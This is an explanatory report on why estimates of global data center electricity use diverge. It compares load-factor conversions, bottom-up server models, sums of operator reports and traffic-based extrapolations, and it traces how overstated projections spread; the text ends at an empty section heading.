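# Why estimates of global data center electricity use diverge: a comparison of methods

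## What the estimates measure and how far apart they are

A data center houses servers, storage systems and networking equipment, along with the cooling and backup power they need. In *Energy demand from AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimated that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, 1.5% of the global total. The agency's figure for 2025 is 485 TWh, according to Eco-Business in *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

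Nobody meters global data center electricity use, and most governments count data centers among commercial buildings in their statistics, so researchers have to estimate the total. Published estimates for 2020 range from about 200 to 1,200 TWh, a factor of six. Those for 2030 range from about 210 to 7,900 TWh, a factor of almost forty, and the highest is a worst-case scenario from 2015.

Some of this difference arises because some estimates are forecasts and others are retrospective. The 1,200 TWh for 2020 comes from the same worst-case scenario, which Andrae and Edler of the Chinese technology company Huawei drew up in 2015, whereas Malmodin and colleagues made their estimate of 223 TWh for that year in 2024. But retrospective estimates also differ widely. In 2025 the research firm Thunder Said Energy put consumption in 2022 at 800 TWh, more than twice what most other analysts had found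 for that year.

*Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025) is the broadest attempt to explain why the estimates differ. George Kamiya is an independent energy analyst, and Vlad Coroamă works at the Roegen Centre for Sustainability in Switzerland. They wrote the review for EDNA, a platform on networked appliances within 4E, a program through which fourteen countries and the European Commission share research on efficient equipment. 4E works under the IEA's auspices but is legally autonomous, and the review's conclusions are Kamiya and Coroamă's own.

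For the EDNA review, Kamiya and Coroamă collected more than 100 publications from 2014 onward, with over 200 scenarios. Nearly half dated from January 2024 or later. They recorded only the electricity that data centers use in operation, excluding equipment manufacturing, cryptocurrency mining, telecommunication networks and people's own devices. They used software to read values from studies that showed results only as charts, and calculated electricity use from an assumed carbon intensity when a study reported only emissions. Their own estimate for 2023 is 300–380 TWh.

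### Capacity and consumption

Companies and banks often describe data centers in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt measures power, the rate at which a facility draws electricity at a given moment, while a terawatt-hour measures the energy it uses over time. One gigawatt running without a pause for the 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. Real facilities draw less than their maximum, so the conversion needs a load factor, meaning the average draw as a share of capacity:

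annual electricity (TWh) = 8.76 × capacity (GW) × load factor

A grid connection capacity of 100 GW corresponds to 438 TWh a year at a load factor of 50% and 745 TWh at 85%. Analysts use load factors near both values. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), puts the average use of grid connections at around 50%, because operators hold a lot of capacity in reserve for backup and maintenance. The consultancy McKinsey forecast 80 GW and 606 TWh for the United States in 2030, which implies a load factor of 86%.

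"Capacity" can mean either the computing load that a building's electrical systems can serve (nameplate capacity) or the maximum that the operator has asked the grid to supply (connection capacity), which also has to cover cooling and a margin. Analysts who start from the computing load must therefore also multiply by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. Smith (2025), in a talk on the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, warned that nameplate capacity need not correspond to peak load "or any value that can be used to convert to estimated consumption".

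Consumption can also change while capacity stays the same. In their reference case for 2030, Smith and colleagues project 649 TWh for the United States, or 148 GW of connections at 50% load. In a variant, they assume that the AI servers answering users' requests are used more heavily and draw more power when idle. This raises the total to 782 TWh, with the same machines and connections.

Kamiya and Coroamă made a questionable conversion of their own. They converted a 2023 figure of 60 GW, from the consultancy BCG, into 526 TWh by multiplying it by the 8,760 hours in a year, which assumes full load all year. That is correct if BCG meant average draw. If it meant capacity, half load would give 263 TWh. BCG's *Breaking Barriers to Data Center Growth* is ambiguous because it describes power "demand" reaching about 130 GW in 2028 and also describes the same growth as nearly 70 GW of additional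 "capacity". BCG did not disclose its method, and Kamiya and Coroamă did not grade the estimate.

The choice of load factor matters just as much for studies that start from lists of actual sites. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) assumed a constant 75% for 2,132 US data centers and estimated their use at 193 TWh. At 50%, the same data centers would use 128 TWh. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) tried several load factors on one set of hyperscale sites, the very large facilities of the biggest cloud and internet companies, and got 68 TWh at 48%, 82 TWh at 58% and 99 TWh at 70%. The IEA now publishes capacity, load factor, PUE and consumption as separate series in the data file for its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), so readers can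 check the conversion.

### What counts as a data center

Two analysts can agree on how much electricity every machine uses and still publish different totals because they count different machines. Cryptocurrency mining is the clearest example. The IEA's *Electricity 2024* gives a figure of 460 TWh for 2022 that includes mining, which Kamiya and Coroamă list as 350 TWh without it. This distinction is easily lost, as when the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics, in *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026*, reported the 460 TWh as data center consumption and mentioned mining only as one cause of rising demand.

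The IEA had also published a lower estimate for the same year on its page *Data Centres and Data Transmission Networks*, with 240–340 TWh for data centers and about 110 TWh more for mining. The IEA's figures for 2022 therefore range from 240 to 460 TWh. Including mining accounts for 110 TWh of that spread, and different inputs account for the rest. The IEA based the 350 TWh estimate on older government-affiliated reports on the United States, Europe and China, while for the lower range it used global models and the reported consumption of large operators.

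For China, it is often unclear whether estimates include mobile networks. Published estimates for 2020 to 2023 range from 150 to 270 TWh. Some are documented as including 5G networks, but the documentation is too thin to tell how many of the others do. In February 2025, the IEA estimated that data centers alone used 70–130 TWh in 2023 and that data transmission networks used another 100 TWh. The total of 170–230 TWh falls within the range of the older estimates, so many of them probably include networks. The IEA's own earlier forecast may have included them too. IEA (2024) forecast that Chinese data centers would use about 300 TWh in 2026 and named the spread of 5G as a major source of the growth. A year later, the agency projected an increase of 175 TWh, or 170%, by 2030, which implied a starting point of only about 100 TWh in 2024.

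Less obvious exclusions and additions also affect the estimates. The World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union counted 195 TWh for 2022 without enterprise data centers, which firms run for their own use. The consultancy Rystad Energy included chip factories in its US figure. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) advises analysts to state whether a projection covers all data centers, only publicly identified ones, or only AI computing.

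### Five classes of method

The choice of what to include can shift a global estimate by about a hundred terawatt-hours. To explain gaps of several hundred terawatt-hours, Kamiya and Coroamă sorted the studies into five classes by calculation method.

A bottom-up model multiplies the number of installed machines by the power each one draws, then adds cooling and other overhead. Because it models the equipment explicitly, an analyst can estimate how a more efficient server or a new regulation would change electricity use. The drawback is that it needs a lot of data, much of it from expensive market research that outsiders cannot check. AI has also made servers more varied, so an average server now represents the whole stock less well. In a presentation, the IEA (2024) described bottom-up modeling as the best option of the past two decades, but said its data had gaps that AI was widening.

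Aggregated totals add up the electricity consumption that companies or countries have measured or estimated. The inputs are usually credible, but they rarely show what inside the data centers used the electricity, which makes them a poor basis for projections. Analysts must also scale up the sum to cover companies or countries that did not report. The two reviewers call this step scope extrapolation, and it is also used with other methods.

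Temporal proxy extrapolation projects a past figure forward using an indicator, such as internet traffic or an annual growth rate, usually with some allowance for improving efficiency. It is transparent and quick to update, but it explains very little. Kamiya and Coroamă distrust it particularly for projections more than two or three years ahead.

Hybrid studies combine methods, with none dominating. Each method can be used to check the others, but the study may have the faults of each and count some electricity twice. The class "other" covers the few remaining approaches, such as economic input-output analysis and system dynamics, which simulates how interacting factors change over time. The equipment maker Schneider Electric used system dynamics to forecast AI electricity consumption. This allowed it to cover a wide range of applications, but it did not disclose the exact factors.

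In the EDNA review, Kamiya and Coroamă use "aggregated totals" for what most of the literature calls "top-down" estimates. They reject the older label for three reasons. First, bottom-up models also rely on worldwide sales statistics, so the contrast with "top-down" is misleading. Second, the totals are themselves sums, added up from server rooms to sites to companies to countries. Third, energy system modelers already use "top-down" for models based on economic growth or employment, which are closer to what data center researchers call extrapolation. Columbia Business School (2026) has since used mostly the same terms to explain why projections vary.

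Most studies mix methods, so the two authors used some discretion in sorting each study by its predominant one. They describe the work of Malmodin and colleagues as bottom-up in one chapter and as a hybrid in another.

### Results for 2023

Thirty-five of the global publications included a value for 2023 or enough information for the reviewers to derive one. Estimates from temporal proxy extrapolation ranged from under 200 to about 2,000 TWh, with a mean of 790 TWh across all scenarios. Bottom-up estimates ranged from 210 to 500 TWh, with a mean of about 390 TWh, and hybrid estimates ranged from 255 to 525 TWh, with a mean of about 365 TWh.

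Kamiya and Coroamă also graded each study on a six-point scale from "low" to "very high". No global study earned the top grade, because no comprehensive official data exist. The averages here cover base cases only:

| Grade | Studies | Estimates | Average for 2023 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 17 | 1,013 |
| Low-medium | 5 | 12 | 387 |
| Medium | 5 | 12 | 400 |
| Medium-high | 4 | 7 | 353 |
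| High | 8 | 12 | 335 |
| Not graded | 6 | 10 | 437 |

Estimates from studies graded low ranged from 480 to 2,000 TWh, and those from studies graded high ranged from 210 to 440 TWh. The average estimate changes most between the lowest grade and the next. From low-medium upward, the averages are within 65 TWh of each other, while estimates within the high group alone differ by a factor of two. The grades therefore help separate the seven low-graded studies from the rest, but are much less useful for choosing among the others.

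### How far to trust the grades

Kamiya and Coroamă had planned to score each study against fixed criteria and weight the scores, but instead they graded the studies by judgment. Each graded alone first, and then they discussed and settled their differences. They do not report how often their first grades agreed.

The two reviewers had a fair reason for avoiding a rigid rating scheme, which they argue would have created an illusion of certainty. Hintemann and Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, a German research organization, had data on virtually every data center in Germany, perhaps 5% of the world's. Malmodin and colleagues had data from operators that, by the team's estimate, had about 50% of the world's data centers, but those operators set different boundaries and reported in different ways. Both teams then extrapolated to the whole world. The broader sample probably supports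 the better extrapolation, but certainly not one ten times better, and the reviewers saw no honest formula for weighing coverage against precision. They rated the German-based work medium-high and the broader study high.

They report that the modeling approach is a good predictor of a study's quality, but this finding is partly circular because the quality of the approach was the first thing they considered when grading. The only reason they state for giving one study a low grade is that it relies mainly on temporal extrapolation. The approach didn't fully determine the grades, however. A 2019 estimate that started from the number of servers also got a low grade, because it relied on three unrepresentative data centers. The results by method are better supported because they don't depend on the grades. Extrapolations span a range of about 1,800 TWh, compared with 290 TWh for bottom-up studies.

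The size of an estimate may also have influenced some grades. Among the US studies, the reviewers gave one by BCG a low grade, partly because its starting figure appeared to be wrong. They gave Guidi and colleagues a medium grade, objecting that a 75% load factor probably overstates consumption. But the research firm SemiAnalysis got a high grade for its global estimate despite a similar objection, that its utilization and PUE assumptions may overstate energy use.

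The two reviewers who graded the estimates had ties to some of the work they graded. They gave a high grade to *Energy Consumption in Data Centres and Broadband Communication Networks in the EU* (Kamiya and Bertoldi, 2024), although Kamiya was one of the two reviewers. They also gave a high grade to the IEA's series of annual estimates. Kamiya was lead author of the 2022 edition, and both reviewers commented on drafts of the next one. Both also peer-reviewed the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The field is small, and it would be hard to find competent reviewers without such ties. The two did not favor their sponsor, EDNA, whose own 2019 estimate received a low-medium grade.

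A more serious limitation is that the high-graded studies are not independent. The IEA's 2017 model extended LBNL's model of US data centers to the world, and Masanet and colleagues updated the IEA model in 2020. The IEA's annual series builds on both of these global models, and a 2020 estimate by the International Telecommunication Union relies mainly on the 2017 version. An error in LBNL's model could affect all four, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

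The type of organization that produced an estimate was a poor guide to its quality. Before 2024, the weakest work came from Huawei, McMaster University and the Shift Project, a French think tank, and the strongest came from a similar mix of companies, academics and public bodies. Peer review did not guarantee quality either, as five of nine peer-reviewed global estimates got a low or low-medium grade. However, Kamiya and Coroamă note that recent reports from consultancies and investment banks, except Deloitte's, tended to rely on extrapolation or disclose too little to be graded.

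## Estimating current use from equipment counts and from reported consumption

Researchers at LBNL have published their bottom-up model of US data centers in enough detail for readers to follow each step of the calculation.

### From shipments to terawatt-hours

The LBNL researchers begin with the number of servers shipped. They buy this data from the market research firm IDC and combine it with an assumed lifetime to calculate the installed base, meaning all the servers switched on in a given year:

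installed base = last year's installed base + shipments − retirements

The number of servers retired in a year equals the number shipped one lifetime earlier. For conventional servers, LBNL uses a lifetime of 4.4 years up to 2019, rising to 5.7 years by 2023. Smith and colleagues use five years for servers with accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI work. By their count, the United States had 30.9 million servers running in 2024, 4.2 million of them with accelerators.

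The next step is to estimate each server's average power. Manufacturers state a rated power, which is the most that all the components together could draw, but servers rarely if ever reach it. For LBNL's 2024 report, Arman Shehabi, Smith and their coauthors used measurements of servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips. During intensive training of AI models, these drew about 78% of their rated power. The researchers settled on 70% for normal operation, since some real work is less demanding. An idle server drew about 18%, which they rounded to 20%. The two levels combine as follows:

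average power = operational power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Utilization is a server's average computing work over a year as a share of its maximum. The researchers multiply average power per server by the number of servers and the 8,760 hours in a year to get the servers' electricity use. They then add the electricity used by storage and networking equipment and multiply the total by PUE to include cooling and other overhead. Smith and colleagues put PUE in 2024 at 1.145 for sites with AI equipment and 1.45 for all US data centers.

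An AI server with a rated power of 10 kW might draw 7 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. At 20% utilization, its average power is 7 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.0 kW. At a PUE of 1.145, it accounts for about 30 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, more than half of which it uses while idle. If its idle power were 3 kW and its utilization 30%, it would average 4.2 kW, which is 40% more. An analyst who assumed it ran at rated power all year would get about 100 MWh.

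Neither utilization nor idle power is well established for AI servers. In 2024 the LBNL researchers assumed 40% utilization for servers that answer users' requests. Industry experts later told them that true utilization was probably much lower, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours. Smith and colleagues therefore switched to the utilization of ordinary enterprise servers, which reaches 20% by 2030, but they had no measurements to confirm either value. In the illustration, going from 40% to 20% utilization lowers average power from 4.0 to 3.0 kW. Some experts also suggested that idle power could reach 50% of rated power where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly, while a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer confirmed the original assumption of 20%.

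The power draw of conventional servers is better documented, but the figures also differ. Market analysts told the LBNL researchers that a typical two-processor server going into data centers in 2023 drew 1,000 W or more at full load. Test results averaged about 750 W in one industry database and 600 W in another. Smith and her coauthors chose 600 W because the servers in the second database had about as many processor cores as those data centers were buying.

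In 2016, LBNL researchers assumed that the power of the largest servers would grow by 7% a year, reaching 20 kW by 2020. The most powerful servers now on the market draw only about 10 kW. Partly for this reason, LBNL has since lowered its estimate of US data center electricity use in 2014 from 70 TWh to about 60 TWh.

### Two answers for 2018

Eric Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues applied the same approach to the whole world in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020). They estimated that data centers used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%, even though the number of applications running on the world's servers grew more than sixfold.

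In *How much energy do data centers really use*, Masanet and Lei (2020) gave three reasons. Manufacturers had made servers and storage drives more efficient. Operators had adopted virtualization software, which lets several applications share one server. And most applications had moved to large cloud data centers with very efficient cooling.

For the same year, Hintemann and Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute estimated 310–330 TWh, also excluding cryptocurrency mining. Both teams used bottom-up models, but their results differ by more than 100 TWh.

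Masanet and colleagues took their total number of servers from a 2018 white paper by the network equipment maker Cisco. *Server stock data* (Hintemann, Hinterholzer and Konrat, 2024) points out that Cisco did not explain how it arrived at its numbers. Borderstep instead worked mainly from its German and other European data, which included the age of the equipment.

Server counts are uncertain enough to produce large differences between estimates. Most market analysts survey companies, but the biggest cloud companies reveal little about what they buy, and manufacturers now build almost half of all servers directly for them. The Taiwanese firm Digitimes counts motherboards instead, which captures more of these servers, and its totals are much higher than its competitors'. Hintemann and colleagues combined the lowest shipment figures with a five-year lifetime and got 63 million servers worldwide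 in 2024. They got 107 million with the highest figures and a six-year lifetime. The longer lifetime accounts for a factor of 1.2, and the choice of shipment data accounts for most of the rest. However, Borderstep did not buy its Digitimes data until 2023, so those data cannot explain its higher estimate for 2018.

Assumptions about how long firms keep servers matter because keeping them longer means more are running, and the extra ones are the least efficient. Assumptions about the move to the cloud matter even more. LBNL assumes that utilization in 2023 was about 17% in small data centers and 48% in hyperscale ones. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) reports PUEs from about 1.1 in hyperscale sites with advanced cooling to over 2.0 in smaller sites. With these values, LBNL's 600 W server would need about three and a half times as much electricity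 to do the same work in a small data center as in a hyperscale one. An analyst who assumes that fewer applications had moved to the cloud by 2018 will therefore get a much higher total.

Kamiya and Coroamă criticized Borderstep for giving few details of how it scaled its European results up to the world. Masanet's group was more open. One of its members, Koomey (2020), linked to the full spreadsheet in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*.

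But scaling cannot be the whole explanation, because the two groups already disagreed about Europe. Masanet and colleagues estimated that data centers in Western Europe used 39 TWh in 2018. A study for the European Commission by Borderstep and the Environment Agency Austria estimated 77 TWh for the EU, which then included the United Kingdom. Kamiya and Bertoldi later used national data to estimate 45–65 TWh for the EU in 2022, and adding 4–8 TWh for the United Kingdom gives 49–73 TWh. Even the top of this range is below Borderstep's figure for four years earlier, so Borderstep's figure was probably too high. The 39 TWh estimate also has weaknesses, as it covers a smaller area and relies partly on US data.

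### Adding up what operators report

Researchers can use company reports to check estimates without counting servers. Kamiya and Coroamă collected data on 60 large operators, which together used 320 TWh in 2023. They estimated that data centers used about 200 TWh of this, and that the rest went to uses such as offices, warehouses and telephone networks.

Estimating data centers' share of a company's electricity use is partly guesswork, because few companies publish it. The share was 67% at Apple, 94% at Salesforce and 98% at Meta, so no single figure would suit every company. Where companies gave no breakdown, Kamiya and Coroamă used other clues, such as data centers' share of emissions or their water consumption. They attributed to data centers about a quarter of the 110 TWh used by China's three big telecommunications operators.

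They then scaled the 200 TWh up to the whole hyperscale and colocation market and added the remaining data centers:

| Step | Low (TWh) | High (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers of the 60 operators | 200 | 200 |
| All hyperscale and colocation sites, if the 60 cover 90% or 70% | 220 | 285 |
| Enterprise data centers | 71 | 71 |
| Other data centers | 10 | 20 |
| Total, rounded | 300 | 380 |

Most of the range comes from the coverage assumption, for which Kamiya and Coroamă show no calculation. In their summary, they say coverage is "at least three-quarters", which would lower the top of the range to about 360 TWh. Some electricity may also be counted twice, because a cloud company that rents space from a colocation firm such as Equinix may report the electricity it uses there, and Equinix may report it too. Kamiya and Coroamă do not describe any correction for this.

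The 71 TWh for enterprise data centers is the weakest number in the table. Kamiya and Coroamă took it from Masanet and colleagues' estimate for 2018 and assumed that it had not changed by 2023. The company sum is therefore not fully independent of the bottom-up models.

The 71 TWh estimate may be too low. Kamiya and Coroamă cite an industry estimate that hyperscale and colocation sites have about 62% of the world's data center capacity. If electricity use were proportional to capacity, their 220–285 TWh for these sites would imply a world total of 355–460 TWh. This probably overstates the total, since enterprise servers do less work on average, but the remaining sites could still use considerably more than 71 TWh.

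The company data also suggest that the disagreement about 2018 is mostly about the server rooms that ordinary firms run for themselves. The 60 operators' data centers used about 100 TWh in 2018, half of what they used in 2023. If their market share was the same in both years, all hyperscale and colocation sites used roughly 110–145 TWh in 2018. For Borderstep's total to be right, the remaining data centers would have had to use about 165–220 TWh, around double Kamiya and Coroamă's 2023 estimate for them, or more. Old equipment and slow migration to the cloud would also have the most effect at these remaining sites.

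As another check, Kamiya and Coroamă added up the best estimates for each region in 2023: 125–200 TWh for North America, 105–180 TWh for Asia Pacific, 55–80 TWh for Europe and 5–10 TWh for everywhere else. The total is 290–470 TWh, with a central estimate of 360 TWh. The United States and China account for three-quarters of the width of this range. For China, they used the IEA's range of 70–130 TWh. A Chinese government research center has published a figure toward the lower end of that range, 77 TWh for 2022.

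The regional sum is a useful check, but it shares sources with the other methods. The US range includes LBNL's model, and the IEA's work on China used reports from some of the same operators as the company sum. The regional sum's range is also wide because its endpoints assume that every region is at its minimum or that every region is at its maximum.

Kamiya and Coroamă adopted the range from the company sum, 300–380 TWh, as their final estimate. It includes both the central regional estimate of 360 TWh and the 335 TWh average of the highly graded global studies. This narrow range does not capture total uncertainty, because it treats both the 200 TWh and the 71 TWh as exact.

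### Why better data are scarce

Mytton and Ashtine traced the 676 sources behind 258 estimates in *Sources of data center energy estimates* (2022). In a blog post about the review, *How much energy do data centers use*, Mytton wrote that only two research groups, Masanet's and Hintemann's, had produced credible global models. Even these two groups' estimates for 2018 differ by more than 100 TWh.

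Outsiders can't easily settle such disagreements, because the firms that sell market data usually forbid modelers to publish it. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* raises this problem with the IEA's estimates, which draw mainly on data from IDC, Omdia and SemiAnalysis. Paid data also involves guesswork, because analysts often estimate chip counts by dividing estimated sales revenue by an assumed average price. Average revenue per server in 2023 was about €6,000 in Statista's figures and €9,500 in Gartner's, so the two firms may have been counting different machines.

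A few countries do have official statistics. Ireland's statistics office found from meter readings that data centers used 21% of the country's electricity in 2023. Singapore publishes a combined figure for information and communications. Kamiya and Coroamă subtracted 0.4 TWh for telecommunications networks and estimated that data centers used about 5 TWh. These national figures cover only a small part of global data center consumption.

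The EU now requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. Wang and colleagues consider this a notable step but object that the reports use broad categories, are not directly linked to electricity meters, and contain little information about small data centers or those inside other buildings. Kamiya and Coroamă's March 2025 review of European estimates listed none that drew on these reports.

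Public data from elsewhere are even scarcer. *Public Data On Data Centre Energy Use* (2025), a briefing from IEA 4E TCP's EDNA platform, looked at programs that require building owners to report energy use. It found data on individual data centers in only twelve US states, counties and cities, and national totals only for France. Together, the US programs captured about 3 TWh in 2022, less than 2% of LBNL's national estimate for 2023. Many owners failed to report. Several places also had data centers that got more than 5% of their energy from natural gas, possibly to generate their own power, which grid meters would miss.

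### Are bottom-up estimates unreliable?

Wang and colleagues think that bottom-up estimates are too unreliable for official energy accounting. They argue that inputs such as PUE and utilization vary widely from site to site, with utilization ranging from under 10% to nearly 100%, and that errors multiply when modelers combine the inputs. They also object that shipment data do not show whether servers are busy, idle or already retired, and that laboratory benchmarks do not represent real workloads.

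The sixfold range of estimates for 2020 that critics of bottom-up models cite first is poor evidence for their case, because the highest figure came from extrapolating internet traffic. The two bottom-up estimates for 2018 differ by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6, which is a serious but much smaller disagreement.

Variation between sites does not necessarily make a global total uncertain. The total depends on averages, so busy and idle sites offset each other as long as the modeler's sample is representative. The LBNL researchers already use different utilization rates for different types of data center, count the power that idle servers draw and remove old servers from the total. They also rejected the benchmark database with unusually powerful servers.

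The objection is stronger where the average itself is a guess, as with the utilization and idle power of AI servers, because an error then affects every such server in the same direction. The effect on past totals was still limited. LBNL estimated in 2024 that AI servers used 40 TWh in the United States in 2023, out of 176 TWh for all data centers. If they actually used 40% more than that, the national total would be about 9% higher. The same error matters more as AI servers' share of electricity use grows.

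Wang and colleagues prefer to rely on electricity meters, though they acknowledge that when a data center shares a meter with offices or shops, the reading doesn't show how much the data center uses. They propose that operators of new facilities register with the grid company and that each record be linked to the site's meter. For existing facilities, they suggest software that detects the steady, round-the-clock demand typical of data centers, and they cite studies in which such software was more than 85–90% accurate. If it works as well on a national scale, it could help most with firms' own server rooms, where company reports and market data are weakest.

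## How projections from traffic and growth rates went wrong

Few research groups attempt detailed server counts. According to the Aspen Global Change Institute's *March 2020 Research Review*, the most authoritative count of the 2010s was published in 2011. Other researchers filled the gap by scaling up older estimates, a method called temporal proxy extrapolation.

### Traffic times electricity per gigabyte

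The most cited example is by Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*. They calculated data center electricity use from two quantities:

annual electricity = data center traffic × electricity per unit of traffic

Traffic here includes data sent between data centers and users, as well as the much larger flows within and between data centers. Cisco had forecast that these larger flows would grow 23% a year up to 2018, and Andrae and Edler continued that rate to 2030. They started from total traffic of 1,400 exabytes (1.4 trillion gigabytes) in 2010 and electricity use of about 0.14 kWh per gigabyte. They lowered the electricity per gigabyte by a fixed percentage each year to allow for more efficient equipment.

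| | Best | Expected | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic in 2030 (EB) | 80,000 | 107,000 | 156,000 |
| Yearly efficiency gain to 2021 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Yearly efficiency gain from 2022 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Electricity in 2020 (TWh) | 345 | 660 | 1,200 |
| Electricity in 2030 (TWh) | 1,137 | 2,967 | 7,993 |

The worst-case projection of data center electricity use in 2030 is seven times the best-case projection. Different assumptions about traffic account for a factor of about two, and different assumptions about efficiency gains before 2022 account for nearly all the rest.

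Andrae and Edler limited later efficiency gains to 5% a year in every scenario because they expected progress in chips to slow. In *Sources of data center energy estimates*, Mytton and Ashtine object that Andrae and Edler never explained why they chose 5% and that their sources for the slowdown were online magazine articles. If efficiency in the best case had kept improving by 15% a year, the same formula would give about 420 TWh for 2030 instead of 1,137.

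Andrae and Edler called their worst case "exorbitant" and thought that economics would probably prevent it. They expected communication technology as a whole to follow a path between the best and expected cases, which for data centers would mean about 500 TWh in 2020 and 2,050 TWh in 2030. But 500 TWh was also too high. Later estimates for 2020 include 223 TWh from Malmodin and colleagues and 270–380 TWh from the Borderstep Institute.

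### Why small differences in efficiency matter so much

If traffic grows by 25% a year for 15 years, it multiplies by 28. If electricity per gigabyte falls by 20% a year over the same period, total use stays flat (1.25 × 0.80 = 1). If it falls by 10% a year, total use rises about sixfold, and if it falls by 5%, about thirteenfold. A forecaster might find all three rates reasonable. Koomey likewise stresses in *Our new article published today in Joule* that traffic can grow without energy use growing, because energy use also depends on how fast efficiency improves.

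Andrae and Edler calculated that electricity use per gigabyte would have to fall by a factor of 17 between 2015 and 2030, or about 17% a year, to keep data centers' total use flat. They expected it to fall by only a factor of four.

Efficiency had been improving faster than Andrae and Edler assumed. Mytton and Ashtine report that network traffic grew by 1,000% in about a decade, while Masanet's group found that data centers' electricity use was almost flat from 2010 to 2018. Together, these figures imply that electricity use per unit of traffic fell by more than 20% a year, compared with 15% in Andrae and Edler's best case. Some evidence of this was available in 2015. Andrae and Edler cite figures from Telecom Italia, whose networks and data centers had become more than 22% more efficient each year since 2010, but they applied a rate that high only to wireless networks.

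Assumptions about the sector's growth and efficiency are still the main source of uncertainty in long-range projections. In *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, Fan, Wilson and colleagues project demand of 1,800–5,000 TWh in 2050. These assumptions affected their result more than assumptions about how the world's population and economy would develop.

### Why traffic is a poor proxy

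Even a perfect forecast of traffic would be a weak basis for estimating electricity use. Kamiya and Coroamă point out that a data center's electricity use depends mostly on how much its servers compute and how much data it stores. They see no relationship between traffic and computation, and only a vague one between traffic and storage. Streaming a film sends gigabytes to the viewer, but the server does little more than read a stored file. A chatbot's answer may be only a few kilobytes, but generating it may keep several high-power chips busy. Andrae and Edler themselves cite a study of video streaming in the United States that found data centers' share of the energy was negligible.

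Traffic can also change without much effect on electricity use because equipment draws power even when lightly used. Mytton and Ashtine cite data from telecommunications companies such as Telefónica, whose networks carried far more traffic when people began working from home in the pandemic, without a proportional rise in energy use. The reviewers accept using kilowatt-hours per gigabyte to divide a known total among users, but not to predict the total.

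Ericsson's *Historical development of ICT footprints* reports that the energy use of information and communication technology (ICT) stayed about level from 2010 to 2015 despite exponential growth in traffic. Ericsson has an interest in this conclusion because it sells network equipment, but Masanet's group found a similar result for data centers.

### Twelve percent a year

Belkhir and Elmeligi (2018), in *Assessing ICT global emissions footprint*, took an estimate of about 254 TWh for 2008 and increased it by 12% a year, a rate based on a market research company's projection. This gave 704 TWh for 2017, 3,070 TWh for 2030 and 9,550 TWh for 2040. At 5% a year, the 2030 figure would be only about 740 TWh.

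The error was already large when they published. Their figure of 704 TWh for 2017 was itself extrapolated over nine years, and it was more than twice Borderstep's estimate for 2018 and more than three times the Masanet group's estimate for that year.

A rate of 12% was plausible as a description of past growth. According to DatacenterDynamics, LBNL researchers found in 2007 that US data centers' electricity use had grown by 90% between 2000 and 2005, or nearly 14% a year. By 2011, however, Koomey had found that US growth was slowing, and in 2016 LBNL reported a plateau. Belkhir and Elmeligi therefore extrapolated from rapid growth that had ended years earlier.

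In the blog post *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, Mytton acknowledges that extrapolation works when few variables affect growth. It is poorly suited to data centers because processors, cooling and the share of work done in the cloud all change at once.

### How the numbers spread

Successive studies reused the assumption that electricity use follows traffic. Mytton and Ashtine trace it to a 2013 report by Corcoran and Andrae, who set out growth scenarios of 7.5%, 14% and 20% a year without showing how they calculated the rates. Andrae and Edler adapted that report in 2015, and the Shift Project adapted Andrae and Edler's work in 2019. The Shift Project's highest scenario for 2025 was 2,040 TWh, more than four times the IEA's later figure for that year.

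A 2018 news feature by a staff journalist at *Nature* brought Andrae and Edler's numbers to a much larger audience. According to Kamiya and Coroamă, by February 2025 the original paper had nearly 1,500 citations, the feature had more than 1,000, and Belkhir and Elmeligi's paper had more than 1,100.

Later work misreported what some of the projections covered. In Andrae and Edler's worst case, communication technology uses 51% of the world's electricity in 2030, and data centers use about 13%. The 51% also includes televisions, phones, networks and the manufacture of all the equipment. Even Mytton and Ashtine attribute the 51% to data centers alone, in a review devoted to tracing sources.

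The Shift Project also used the 2015 model to estimate that an hour of video streaming causes 3.2 kg of CO2 emissions. *Le Monde*, *The Guardian* and other newspapers repeated the figure, and several outlets reported that half an hour of Netflix caused the same emissions as driving almost four miles. In 2020, Kamiya published a fact check with the IEA and the climate news site Carbon Brief. He found that the Shift Project had confused bytes with bits. A byte is eight bits, so this mistake alone made the result eight times too high. Kamiya and Coroamă later put the full overstatement at about a hundredfold, so outdated inputs and other questionable assumptions account for the remaining factor of about twelve.

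Andrae also lowered his own expected figure for 2030, from 2,967 TWh in the 2015 paper to 974 TWh in *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030* (2020). In the later paper, he conceded that traffic "may not be the best proxy" for computing electricity and suggested counting computing operations instead. He also agreed with DatacenterDynamics that the widely quoted older figures seemed too high.

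The corrections spread less widely than the original claims. In *Powering the beast*, a January 2021 column for *Physics World*, McKenzie (2021) still wrote that the internet would use a fifth of the world's electricity by 2025. The Shift Project, however, lowered its estimates of data center electricity use. Its 2019 report gave 559–593 TWh for 2017, and its 2021 report gave 393 TWh for 2019.

### An earlier round of the same dispute

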